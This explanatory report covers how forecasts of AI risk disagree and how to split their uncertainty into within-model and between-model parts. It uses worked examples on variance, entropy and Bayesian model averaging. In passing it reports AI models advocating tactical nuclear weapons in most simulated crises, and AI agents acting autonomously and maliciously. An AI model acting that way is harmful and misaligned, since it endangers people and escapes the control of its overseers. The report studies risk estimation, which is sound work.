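# Model disagreement and between-model uncertainty in forecasting AI risk

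## What does it mean for forecasts of AI risk to disagree?

Companies, governments and researchers try to forecast the harm that AI systems may do because they have to decide which systems to release, and with what safeguards, before they can observe that harm. Their forecasts come from statistical models, causal models of how an attack or accident would unfold, human experts and, more recently, AI systems. These forecasts often differ by a factor of ten or more. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opens with a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.001 and people worried about AI put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high.

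Two groups can give different forecasts of AI risk for several reasons. They may disagree about the world, such as how fast AI will improve or how well people will respond to its dangers. They may have different events in mind. Or one group may be reporting a hunch and the other the result of a calculation. Averaging the two numbers makes sense in only some of these cases, so anyone who wants to combine the forecasts, or act on them, first has to work out why they differ.

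### Three uses of the word "model"

"Model" can mean either the AI system being assessed or the assumptions and equations that risk analysts use to estimate harm. Some analysts now also ask AI models such as GPT or Claude for probabilities, which makes those models forecasters too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk models" where possible to distinguish the analysts' models from the AI.

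In this report, a *forecasting model* is an explicit procedure that turns assumptions and data into a forecast of what AI will be able to do or what harm it will cause, not an AI system. A *language model* is an AI system such as GPT or Claude, whether it is being assessed or supplying the forecast. A *source* is any forecasting model, person or language model that gives a forecast.

All of these can appear in one study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds forecasting models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use language models. The numbers in the forecasting models come partly from human security experts and partly from language models playing the role of experts.

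### From an AI system to an estimate of harm

Safety engineers usually define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international safety standards are based. It also cites a 1981 scheme by Kaplan and Garrick that starts with a scenario and describes risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. *Deployment risk* is the probability and severity of harm from using a released AI system under stated conditions over a stated period.

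A forecast of AI harm also depends on the conditions of use and the period it covers. The same system may do very different amounts of harm if only a few vetted customers can use it than if anyone can download it for free. A probability of harm per hour differs from a probability per year. The US aviation regulator, for instance, requires that failures that would bring an aircraft down occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once per 114,155 years of continuous flight.

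A score on a test of AI capability may show that a language model can solve certain hacking problems in a laboratory, but it does not measure deployment risk, which also depends on how many people will try such attacks, whom they will target, and how much harm they will do. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a forecasting model, not as its output.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, get from the one to the other by multiplying three terms:

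expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals launch 1,000 attacks of a certain kind in a year with the help of an AI system. One in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year.

The actual method starts from a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each term would change if attackers had a system with a given test score, giving a most likely value and a range. A computer draws values at random from these ranges many thousands of times and calculates the harm for each draw, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a distribution of possible annual harm.

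The chain also helps show where people disagree. If one analyst arrives at 10 million dollars and another at 1 million, they can compare their figures for attempts, success and cost to see which differ. Many headline forecasts don't give component figures that could be compared this way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who state a p(doom), their probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, are "just giving you their gut feeling."

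### Randomness and ignorance

Even if every number in the invented example were exactly right, next year's harm would still be uncertain, because luck decides which attacks succeed. If the 1,000 attempts are independent, the number of successes will fall between 4 and 16 in about nineteen years out of twenty. Risk analysts call this randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty. In this example it changes the result by a factor of about two, so it cannot explain a 250-fold gap between two forecasts.

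The other kind is *epistemic* uncertainty, or ignorance. Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. The strength of the evidence for a star is 1/6, because only one of the six faces certainly has one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might have stars too. If you had seen all six faces, the three numbers would be the same.

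The answer of 1 in 3 also assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who gives each hidden face an even chance of a star gets 5 in 12. Both people have read the visible faces correctly, and if they could see all the faces they would agree on the chance of a star, though neither could predict the roll. For the same reason, disagreement between careful forecasters comes mostly from ignorance.

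Lohn thinks that the uncertainty in forecasts of existential risk from AI comes far more from ignorance than from randomness. Analysts can collect statistics on ordinary cyber intrusions because they happen often, but an AI catastrophe has no history of repeated events. Touzet and colleagues add that the behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict because developers train them on data instead of designing them part by part, and so have no full blueprint to work from.

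Experiments can turn only some of this ignorance into measured randomness. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That rate is precise, but we can't infer from it how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice during one.

### Doubt about inputs and doubt about structure

A forecaster can be unsure of the numbers that go into a forecasting model or of how the model combines them. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates deals with the first kind, which he calls parameter uncertainty. In the example, the chance of success might be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100, which would lower the expected harm to 1 million dollars.

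*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which causes, links and equations belong in the forecasting model. Suppose the 1-in-100 chance comes from two steps, breaking into a network and then avoiding detection, and each works 1 time in 10. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified, because the capabilities of language models tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the extreme case, every attacker who gets through the first step also gets through the second. The overall chance is then 1 in 10, and the expected harm is 100 million dollars instead of 10 million.

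No input has changed. An analyst could spend months improving the estimates for the two steps and never come across the error.

A model's structure may also leave out sources of uncertainty. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of existential risk from AI and argues that two further kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of the probability of doom. In decision theory, option uncertainty is doubt about what a given course of action would lead to. State-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of possible situations is complete. More data on the listed situations does not remove this doubt.

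### Uncertainty within and between models

Suppose two analysts publish the two versions of the attack model. The first treats the steps as independent and reports 10 million dollars, with a range of 5 to 20 million. The second assumes that one capability drives both steps and reports 100 million, with a range of 50 to 200 million. Each range expresses *within-model uncertainty*, the spread of outcomes that remains if that source is right. The gap between the two estimates reflects *between-model uncertainty*, the spread of the sources' central estimates around their weighted mean. A standard formula for variance adds the two parts. Someone who reads only the first report sees a fairly confident forecast and can't tell from it that another analyst's estimate is ten times higher.

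The names come from statistics, where the sources are usually equations, but the distinction applies equally well to people and language models. It only partly matches the earlier distinctions. Randomness falls within a model, as does doubt about inputs when the analyst gives them ranges. Doubt about structure often appears between models, but two experts who agree on structure also produce between-model uncertainty if they plug different success rates into the same chain.

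A model structure that nobody has thought of contributes to neither part. *Model uncertainty*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the example of the years before the financial crisis of 2007, when many investors relied on models that assumed economic stability. A comparison of those models could have shown close agreement without protecting the investors from the crisis.

### Rival models, and models of different harms

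The cyber study by Murray and colleagues contains nine forecasting models, each describing a different attack scenario. One covers a type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and another covers the disruption of infrastructure. The differences between the models' results are therefore not between-model uncertainty.

How to combine two forecasts depends on whether they estimate the same harm. Suppose one model forecasts $10 million of expected annual harm and another forecasts $100 million. If both describe the same ransomware attacks, they cannot both be right. A reader who trusts them equally might take the average, $55 million, but adding them would count the same attacks twice. If one describes ransomware and the other describes attacks on power stations, both can be right, and the expected harm from the two together is $110 million, which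 the average would understate by half.

Expected harms from different scenarios can be added even if the scenarios are connected, as long as no loss is counted twice. Adding the scenarios' probabilities, however, can overstate the chance that at least one occurs. If two independent events each have a 0.1 chance of happening this year, the chance of at least one is 0.19. If the events are linked, that chance can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2.

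An estimate of total risk also covers only the scenarios that somebody has modelled. Even in cybersecurity, where analysts have good catalogues of attack methods, Jackson and colleagues find that coverage is partial, and they suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. The totals are lower bounds only if the individual estimates are not too high.

### Different answers to different questions

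Sources may also differ because they are answering different questions, often because they define "catastrophe" differently. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", for example a world population that stays below 1 million for at least a million years. A person could consistently give the first event a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.001. Lohn's brief switches from "existential catastrophes" to "extinction" when it discusses these figures. One reader of the institute's summary estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

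The forecast period can matter just as much. A constant risk of 0.001 a year adds up to about 0.07 over 75 years, so two forecasters who agree completely can publish numbers about seventy times apart if one reports the risk for a single year and the other for all 75. When the two groups in the study considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. That question changed both the period and the outcome, so these figures alone cannot show how much each contributed.

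Differences in the assumed conditions of release are easier to overlook. One forecast may assume that the developer's safeguards work, while another assumes that attackers have removed them. Forecasts may also measure different things, with one giving the total harm from cyberattacks and another only the part that AI adds. A forecast also depends on its purpose. Jackson and colleagues note that a regulator enforcing a risk threshold may want conservative assumptions and an upper bound, whereas a rough estimate may be enough for choosing which safeguard to work on first.

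Lohn raises the subtler possibility that people mean different things by a probability. He divides an expert's view into certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance, which add up to one. The probability is then C/(C+N). A sceptic with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 gets 0.001, while a concerned expert with the same C but an N of only 0.0015 gets 0.25. The two would see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for these quantities, and Lohn reads the reasons they gave as a sign that the groups did differ in their evidence for catastrophe.

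The simplest way to check whether wording explains a gap between forecasts is to ask every source about the same outcome, over the same period and under the same conditions, and see how much of the gap remains. The two groups in the study answered the same question, with the same written definition and the same date. Differences in wording explain many gaps between published forecasts, but they are a poor explanation of the gap between these two groups.

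### Why outcomes have not settled the matter

In other fields, events eventually show which forecast was right. An insurer, for example, can check a model of flood risk against the record of floods. Jackson and colleagues observe that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record, because the catastrophes have not happened and nobody has documented the near misses well. Waiting for a catastrophe to provide the evidence would defeat the purpose of the forecast.

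Forecasts of some AI risks are easier to check. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by ten, and the yearly totals barely change, some part of the model needs revision. But Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates of this damage vary widely between sources, and that incident records often omit whether AI played a part. Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as a different kind of partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk so far.

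Only indirect evidence exists for the largest harms. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, and also that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Such incidents are evidence about particular steps in a causal chain. How much they should change the probability of the final harm depends on the chain, and forecasters often disagree about what that chain is.

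Even reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the concerned group gave it 0.75, so it would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only about 4 to 3. An observer who started with equal confidence in the two groups would end with roughly 57% confidence in the sceptics and 43% in the concerned group.

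## How is uncertainty split into within-model and between-model parts?

When nobody can tell which of several models' forecasts is right, statisticians can treat the forecasts as a mixture. They give each model a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and imagine picking a model at random according to the weights, then drawing an outcome from its forecast. The variance of the outcome (its average squared distance from the mean) is exactly the sum of a within-model part and a between-model part.

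### The law of total variance

Let source k have weight wₖ, mean mₖ and standard deviation sₖ. The mean of the mixture, m, is the weighted average of the sources' means. If the draw picks source k and then outcome y, the distance from y to the overall mean has two pieces:

y − m = (y − mₖ) + (mₖ − m)

Squaring this gives (y − mₖ)², (mₖ − m)² and a cross term, 2(y − mₖ)(mₖ − m). Over many draws from source k, (y − mₖ)² averages sₖ², by the definition of a standard deviation. The cross term averages zero, because deviations from a source's own mean cancel out. Source k therefore contributes sₖ² + (mₖ − m)², and the weighted average over all the sources is

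total variance = Σ wₖsₖ² + Σ wₖ(mₖ − m)²

The sum on the left is the within-model part, the weighted mean of the sources' variances. The sum on the right is the between-model part, the weighted variance of their means.

This identity is the law of total variance. Dustin and Clarke (2024) show in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* that it reproduces the variance formula in a standard tutorial, *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999). In Bayesian model averaging, each weight is the probability that a model is right given the data, but the identity holds for any weights.

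Suppose three forecasting models estimate the yearly damage from misuse of an AI system, in millions of dollars:

| Model | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Within-model contribution | Between-model contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 84.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 60 | 30 | 180 | 273.8 |
| All | 1 | 23 | 24.2 | 222.5 | 361 |

The total variance is 583.5, and 62% of it is between the models. The split uses variances because standard deviations don't add. The within-model and between-model standard deviations are about 15 and 19, which sum to 34, but the total standard deviation is about 24.

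An analyst who chose model A for its high weight and ignored the others would report $10 million, give or take $5 million. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, criticised this habit of searching for one best model and then treating it as known to be correct. This habit leaves out the between-model part of the uncertainty, so the resulting ranges are often too narrow.

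Dustin and Clarke read a large between-model part as a sign that the choice of model matters more than the spread within each model. That is fair for this set of models, but the between-model share depends heavily on which models are included. Model C supplies about three quarters of the between-model part and even more of the within-model part. Dropping C and scaling the weights of A and B up to 0.625 and 0.375 reduces the between-model share from 62% to 31% and the standard deviation from 24 to 9, even though there is no new evidence about the damage. The between-model part also falls to zero if one model has all the weight, however much the others disagree with it.

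Analysts can apply the law more than once, and what counts as "between" depends on how they group the sources. If A and B share a causal structure and differ only in their inputs, the 361 divides into 342.25 between the two structures and 18.75 between A and B. Dustin and Clarke call the law a conservation law because every division adds up to the same total.

The between-model part also compares only the models' means. One model might forecast damage of exactly $10 million a year, while another forecasts a 1% chance of $1 billion and a 99% chance of no damage. Both have a mean of $10 million, so the between-model part is zero, even though they disagree about whether a disaster is possible. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a split based on variance misses disagreement about the shape of a distribution, which a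 split based on entropy can detect.

### Why the share misleads for rare events

Many forecasts of AI risk concern a yes-or-no event. Suppose three equally weighted sources put the chance that a system fails in a single use at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, a forecast that gives failure a probability p has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p).

The average probability is 0.037, so the total variance is 0.037 × 0.963, or 0.0356. The between-model part is the variance of the three probabilities, 0.0020. This is only 5.6% of the total variance, even though the highest forecast is a hundred times the lowest.

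The arithmetic is right, but the share measures how much knowing which source is correct would help predict the next use. It would help very little, because even if the most pessimistic source is right, nine uses in ten succeed, and which one fails is a matter of chance. The disagreement does not affect the total variance. If all three sources gave 0.037, the total would still be 0.0356, and the between-model part would be zero.

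For a yes-or-no event, the between-model share of the variance cannot exceed the highest probability that any source gives. If that highest probability is P and the mean is m, each source's probability p satisfies p² ≤ P × p, so the variance of the probabilities is at most m(P − m). Dividing by the total variance, m(1 − m), shows that the between-model share is at most (P − m)/(1 − m), which is no larger than P. If no source gives a probability above 0.10, disagreement can account for at most a tenth of the variance, even if the other sources put the chance of failure at one in a trillion.

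The spread of the forecasts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), is a better measure of the disagreement. Multiplying the odds by ten always moves a forecast the same distance on this scale.

| Three forecasts | Highest divided by lowest | Between-model share of variance | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 2.3 | 10.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.10 | 100 | 5.6% | 1.92 |
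| 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 100 | 0.5% | 1.88 |

The share of variance makes the mildest disagreement in the table look like the most serious. Dividing every forecast by ten also divides the share by ten, but hardly changes the spread in log-odds. A standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds means that a typical source's odds differ from the centre by a factor of about seven.

Log-odds treat the step from one in a million to one in 100,000 like the step from 0.01 to about 0.1, though the second adds far more expected harm. They are also undefined if a source gives a probability of exactly zero. With three sources, it is clearest to list the three probabilities. All of these figures are for a single use of the system, and disagreement matters much more when people use it thousands of times.

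### When each source gives several answers

The examples so far assume that each source's mean is known exactly, but often it isn't. A language model may give a different estimate each time someone asks the same question, so the average of a few answers depends partly on chance. Three language models with identical long-run averages would still produce different averages after four answers each, and the plain formula would count those differences as disagreement.

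One-way analysis of variance corrects for this. For K sources with n answers each, it starts from two quantities called mean squares:

within mean square = sum of (answer − its source's average)² ÷ K(n − 1)

between mean square = n × sum of (source's average − overall average)² ÷ (K − 1)

In an invented example, an analyst asks three language models four times each for the yearly damage from some misuse, in millions of dollars:

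| Language model | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 11 |
| L2 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 15 |
| L3 | 9, 13, 13, 17 | 13 |

The within mean square is 8 and the between mean square is 16. The three averages have a variance of 4, but run-to-run variation alone would give an average of four answers a variance of 8/4, or 2. The corrected estimate of the between-source variance subtracts that noise:

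between-source variance = (between mean square − within mean square) ÷ n = (16 − 8) ÷ 4 = 2

In this example, half of the apparent disagreement between sources was noise. If subtracting the noise gives a negative number, analysts usually report the between-source variance as zero. The *intraclass correlation* is the between-source variance divided by the sum of the between-source and within-source variances, here 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2. Without the correction for noise, it would have been 0.33. It is also the expected correlation between two answers from the same source.

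Even the estimate of 0.2 is unreliable. If the answers follow a bell curve and the three language models have the same long-run average, a ratio of mean squares of 2 or more would still occur about 19% of the time, so the analyst can't tell from these twelve answers whether the models disagree at all. The method also divides by K − 1 because it treats the sources as a sample from a larger population. To describe only these three models, weighted equally, the analyst would multiply the between-model variance of 2 by 2/3.

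Run-to-run variation in a source's stated estimate is separate from the within-model uncertainty around that estimate. If every answer in the example had a standard deviation of $6 million, the total variance would be 36 (within answers) + 8 (between runs) + 2 (between language models) = 46, and only 4% of it would be between the models. The same forecasts can therefore have a between-model share of 4% and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, which leaves out the variance within answers.

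In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) apply this estimator to a neural network that forecasts the weather from raw observations. They create seven versions by adding random noise where the network reads in the observations, then run each version forward seven times while randomly switching off parts of the network. This gives 49 forecasts in seven groups, one for each version. Variance between the groups reflects uncertainty in the observations, and it made up 13% of the total variance after one day and 4% after ten days. Variance within the groups reflects uncertainty in the network's rules for how weather develops.

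Almeida and colleagues then checked the split by withholding data from the most influential satellite instrument. The observation part rose by 66 to 84% over the first four days, while the model part changed by about 10% at most. In this design, the between-group part represents randomness in the observations and the within-group part represents ignorance about the model, which is the reverse of the usual reading. They warn that the split is approximate, because the method attributes variance to components of the network and cannot recover true types of uncertainty.

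### Entropy and ensembles of neural networks

Machine-learning researchers often make a similar split with entropy in place of variance. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at even odds, where it is 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

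The sources in this case are usually an ensemble, a group of neural networks that researchers train on the same task from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the standard formula:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + mutual information

The mutual information measures how much you would learn about the outcome, on average, from knowing which network made the forecast. It is zero when all the networks agree. Researchers commonly label the average entropy "aleatoric" and the mutual information "epistemic".

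For the forecasts of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10, the total entropy is 0.158 nats, of which 0.130 is average entropy (the within-model part) and 0.029 is mutual information (the between-model part). The between-model share is 18%, about three times the share of variance. With entropy, the share is also larger than for the milder disagreement between 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, where it is 8%. But it still shrinks for rare events, falling to 11% when all three forecasts are ten times smaller.

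Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) explain part of the reason in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. With a finite number of networks, some combinations of average entropy and mutual information are impossible. When the networks are confident enough, the average entropy must be larger than the mutual information. Christensen and colleagues prove where the boundary between possible and impossible combinations lies for outcomes with two classes, and conjecture that the same holds for more.

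The researchers also trained ensembles of image classifiers of different sizes. Larger networks were more accurate and more confident, and the mutual-information share fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the share. The share can therefore change with the number of networks and their confidence, as well as with how much is known about the images. When the researchers used the two parts to detect kinds of image that the networks had never seen, the part meant to measure randomness often did better than the part meant to measure ignorance.

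Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. In practice, researchers tend to take "reducible" to mean that more training data would remove the uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition contradicts the mutual-information measure.

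His counterexample has two situations. All the training data come from the first, where the label is a fair coin flip. In the second, the label always equals a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second label involves no randomness, since anyone who knew the bit would know the label, so all of a forecaster's uncertainty about it is mutual information. Yet more coin flips from the first situation would not reduce that uncertainty, while a single observation from the second would remove it. Similarly, more tests of an AI system in one setting may not reduce uncertainty about how it behaves in another.

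Young then trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem, in which the true mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training. The networks had all learned the same hedged forecast, so their disagreement nearly vanished even though the uncertainty it was meant to measure remained. In another experiment, which used linear models with more parameters than data points, the disagreement depended on how widely the random starting values varied.

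In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) use decision theory to interpret mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty an unlimited supply of new data would remove, and show that this estimate can be badly wrong. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites results in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the data contain real randomness. It instead splits the variance of each label.

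The standard reading can still hold under strict conditions. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) considers predictors whose spread of forecasts matches the actual spread of probabilities among the cases they treat alike. For such a predictor, the average entropy equals the average real randomness. Starting an ensemble's members from different random numbers is not enough to meet this condition.

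Variance and entropy are both legitimate measures of uncertainty, and the choice between them depends on the decision at hand. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that variance is the expected loss of someone who gives a single number and is penalized by its squared error. Entropy is the expected loss of someone who gives a whole distribution and is penalized according to how improbable it made the actual outcome. For either measure, "within" and "between" are safer names for the parts than "randomness" and "ignorance".

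### Similar models that are all wrong

Suppose three equally weighted models forecast yearly damage of $9 million, $10 million and $11 million, each with a standard deviation of $5 million. In units of millions of dollars squared, the within-model variance is 25 and the between-model variance is 0.67, less than 3% of the total. If the true average is $60 million, the mean forecast is off by $50 million, and its squared error is 2,500, about a hundred times the total variance.

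Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the missing term. For squared error, the average squared distance between a draw from the mixture and the true mean is

bias² + between-model part + within-model part = 2,500 + 0.67 + 25

Forecasters can calculate the within-model and between-model variance from their own models. To calculate the bias, which is the distance between the average forecast and the truth, they would also need to know the truth. A small between-model variance shows that the models agree, but their average forecast could still be far from the truth.

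In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 datasets for which they knew the range of plausible truths, and used them to test 17 methods of estimating uncertainty. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible truths more closely than they tracked the full expected error, so they missed the predictors' bias. For instance, a network too simple for its task can be confidently wrong even when the spread is almost zero.

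Draper describes a 1980 exercise in which a Stanford working group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten leading models of the oil market under twelve scenarios. Under the scenario the group called a plausible median case, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. Governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

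Assuming a bell curve, that range implies a between-model variance of roughly 53, while the squared error of the average was 676. The range did not include the variation around each model's forecast or the differences between scenarios, and Draper thought the scenarios probably mattered most. One of the other eleven scenarios had produced forecasts fairly similar to what happened.

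## How does Bayesian model averaging weight rival models?

Bayesian model averaging combines rival forecasts, weighting each model by how plausible it seemed before some data arrived and how well it predicted those data. Hoeting and colleagues present the method as a way to correct the overconfidence that comes from relying on a single model. The method works best when one of the models is right and the data can distinguish it from the others. Forecasters of AI risk rarely have such data, so their weights depend heavily on prior judgement.

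### From prior weights to an averaged forecast

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each model k a prior weight πₖ, the probability that it is the right one, judged before seeing the data. The prior weights add up to one.
2. Find the model's marginal likelihood Lₖ, the probability it gave to the data that arrived. If the model has unknown inputs θ, average over the values it allowed for them: Lₖ = ∫ p(data | θ, k) p(θ | k) dθ.
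3. Multiply the two and rescale, so that the new weights also add up to one: wₖ = πₖLₖ ÷ Σ πⱼLⱼ. This is the posterior weight.
4. Average the models' predictions for the outcome y, using the posterior weights: p(y | data) = Σ wₖ p(y | data, k).

Draper considers all of this technical except the choice of models and their prior weights, where he thinks an analyst is most likely to look mistaken in hindsight.

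The three equally weighted sources in the earlier example put the chance of failure per use at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10. Suppose the system then completes 100 uses without a failure. If the uses are independent, the probability of this record under a source's estimate p is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of failure per use | Prior weight | Probability of 100 clean uses | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.905 | 0.712 |
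| 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.366 | 0.288 |
| 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |

After 100 uses without a failure, the mean chance of failure falls from 0.037 to 0.0036. The 0.10 source loses almost all its weight, because a clean record had only about one chance in 38,000 under its estimate. Even an analyst who began 99% sure of that source, and split the other 1% equally between its rivals, would now give it a weight of only 0.4%. About 80% of the remaining risk comes from the 0.01 source, although it has only 29% of the weight. If the 101st use failed, that source's weight would rise to 80% and the mean to 0.0083.

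A model with zero prior weight keeps zero weight regardless of the data. Draper takes this as a reason to start with a broad set of models, but he also shows why the set can't include every possible model. A fully general model of just ten yes-or-no outcomes has 1,023 free probabilities, far too many to estimate from ten observations.

### When the data cannot separate the models

The same 100 uses provide almost no evidence about rarer failures. Suppose one model puts the risk per use at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten thousand. The probability of no failures in 100 uses is 0.9999 under the first model and 0.990 under the second. If the models start with equal weights, they end with weights of 0.502 and 0.498, and the mean risk per use stays at about 5 in 100,000.

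The prior weights therefore determine the mean risk. An analyst who began 90% confident in the lower figure ends with a mean risk of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 9 in 100,000 for one who began 90% confident in the higher figure. It would take about 23,000 uses without a failure to favour the lower figure by ten to one. A single failure would favour the higher figure by a hundred to one, but if that failure is a catastrophe, the evidence comes too late to help prevent it.

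The weights also depend on the priors on each model's unknown parameters. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) warns that the weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, whereas estimates within a given model are usually much more robust. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) describe a parameter whose value probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 hardly changes the fitted model, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about ten.

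Something similar can happen with the 100 clean uses. Suppose one model treats every failure rate from 0 to 0.10 as equally likely, and another does the same for every rate from 0 to 1. After the clean record, both give a 0.0098 chance that the next use fails. But the first gets ten times the weight of the second, because the second put most of its probability on high failure rates, which are unlikely given the clean record. How the weight is split between these two doesn't affect the averaged forecast, since their forecasts now agree. But if an analyst includes only one of them alongside a third model, the first would get ten times as much weight relative to the third as the second would.

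Bayesian model averaging can fail to settle on the correct model even when that model is in the set. Yao and colleagues ran a simulation with 15 regression models, one of which was correct. With large samples, almost every method they tried settled on the correct model, but Bayesian model averaging did not. They attribute this to the priors placed on the models' inputs.

### A record from a different kind of use

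A long record may contain no evidence about the question at hand. For example, two models might both estimate a 0.001 chance of failure when a person supervises the AI system, but estimate 0.001 and 0.10 without supervision. Observing more supervised uses would not change the models' weights, because both models make identical predictions about those uses. With equal weights, the mean risk for unsupervised use would remain 0.0505. The same difficulty arises when a developer retrains the system or gives it new tools.

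Draper's analysis of the space shuttle Challenger uses real data to illustrate the problem. The shuttle exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The night before, engineers and managers discussed whether the cold would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. They had records from 23 earlier flights, none launched below 53°F, and the forecast for the launch was 31°F.

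Draper gave equal prior weights to six models of how the chance of damage to a joint's main O-ring depended on launch conditions. Five of them fitted the earlier flights well and gave almost identical predictions over the range of temperatures on those flights, but their mean estimates of the chance of damage at 31°F ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The data were not enough to tell which of the five was right, but they reduced the weight of the sixth model, in which temperature had no effect, from 0.167 to 0.005. This was useful because some of the people involved in the launch decision had favoured the view that temperature had no effect.

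The averaged estimate was 0.88, about the same as in an earlier analysis that used only one of the models. The 90% range widened from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1, but this did not change the practical conclusion, since the risk was unacceptable under either analysis.

### Near-copies count twice

Three of Draper's models differed only in the shape of the curve linking temperature to damage. Together they received 87% of the posterior weight, partly because they fitted well and partly because there were three of them. If the three combined had been given the same prior weight as each of the other models, their combined posterior weight would have been 69%, and the averaged estimate would have fallen from 0.88 to 0.84.

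The effect can be much larger. If someone adds a second copy of the 0.10 source to the three-source example and gives all four entries equal weight, the mean risk before any data rises from 0.037 to 0.053, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system. A hundred clean uses would make this copy harmless, because both versions would lose nearly all their weight. Data are much less effective at correcting for copies of plausible models. A second copy of the 0.01 source would keep much of its weight and raise the mean after the clean uses from 0.0036 to 0.0050.

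*Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) credits the statistician Edward George with first pointing out this problem, in 1999. The usual remedy is a *dilution prior*. As *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) explains, the analyst gives a weight to a cluster of similar models and then divides it among them. In the example, the two copies of the 0.10 source would get one sixth each, which brings the mean back to 0.037.

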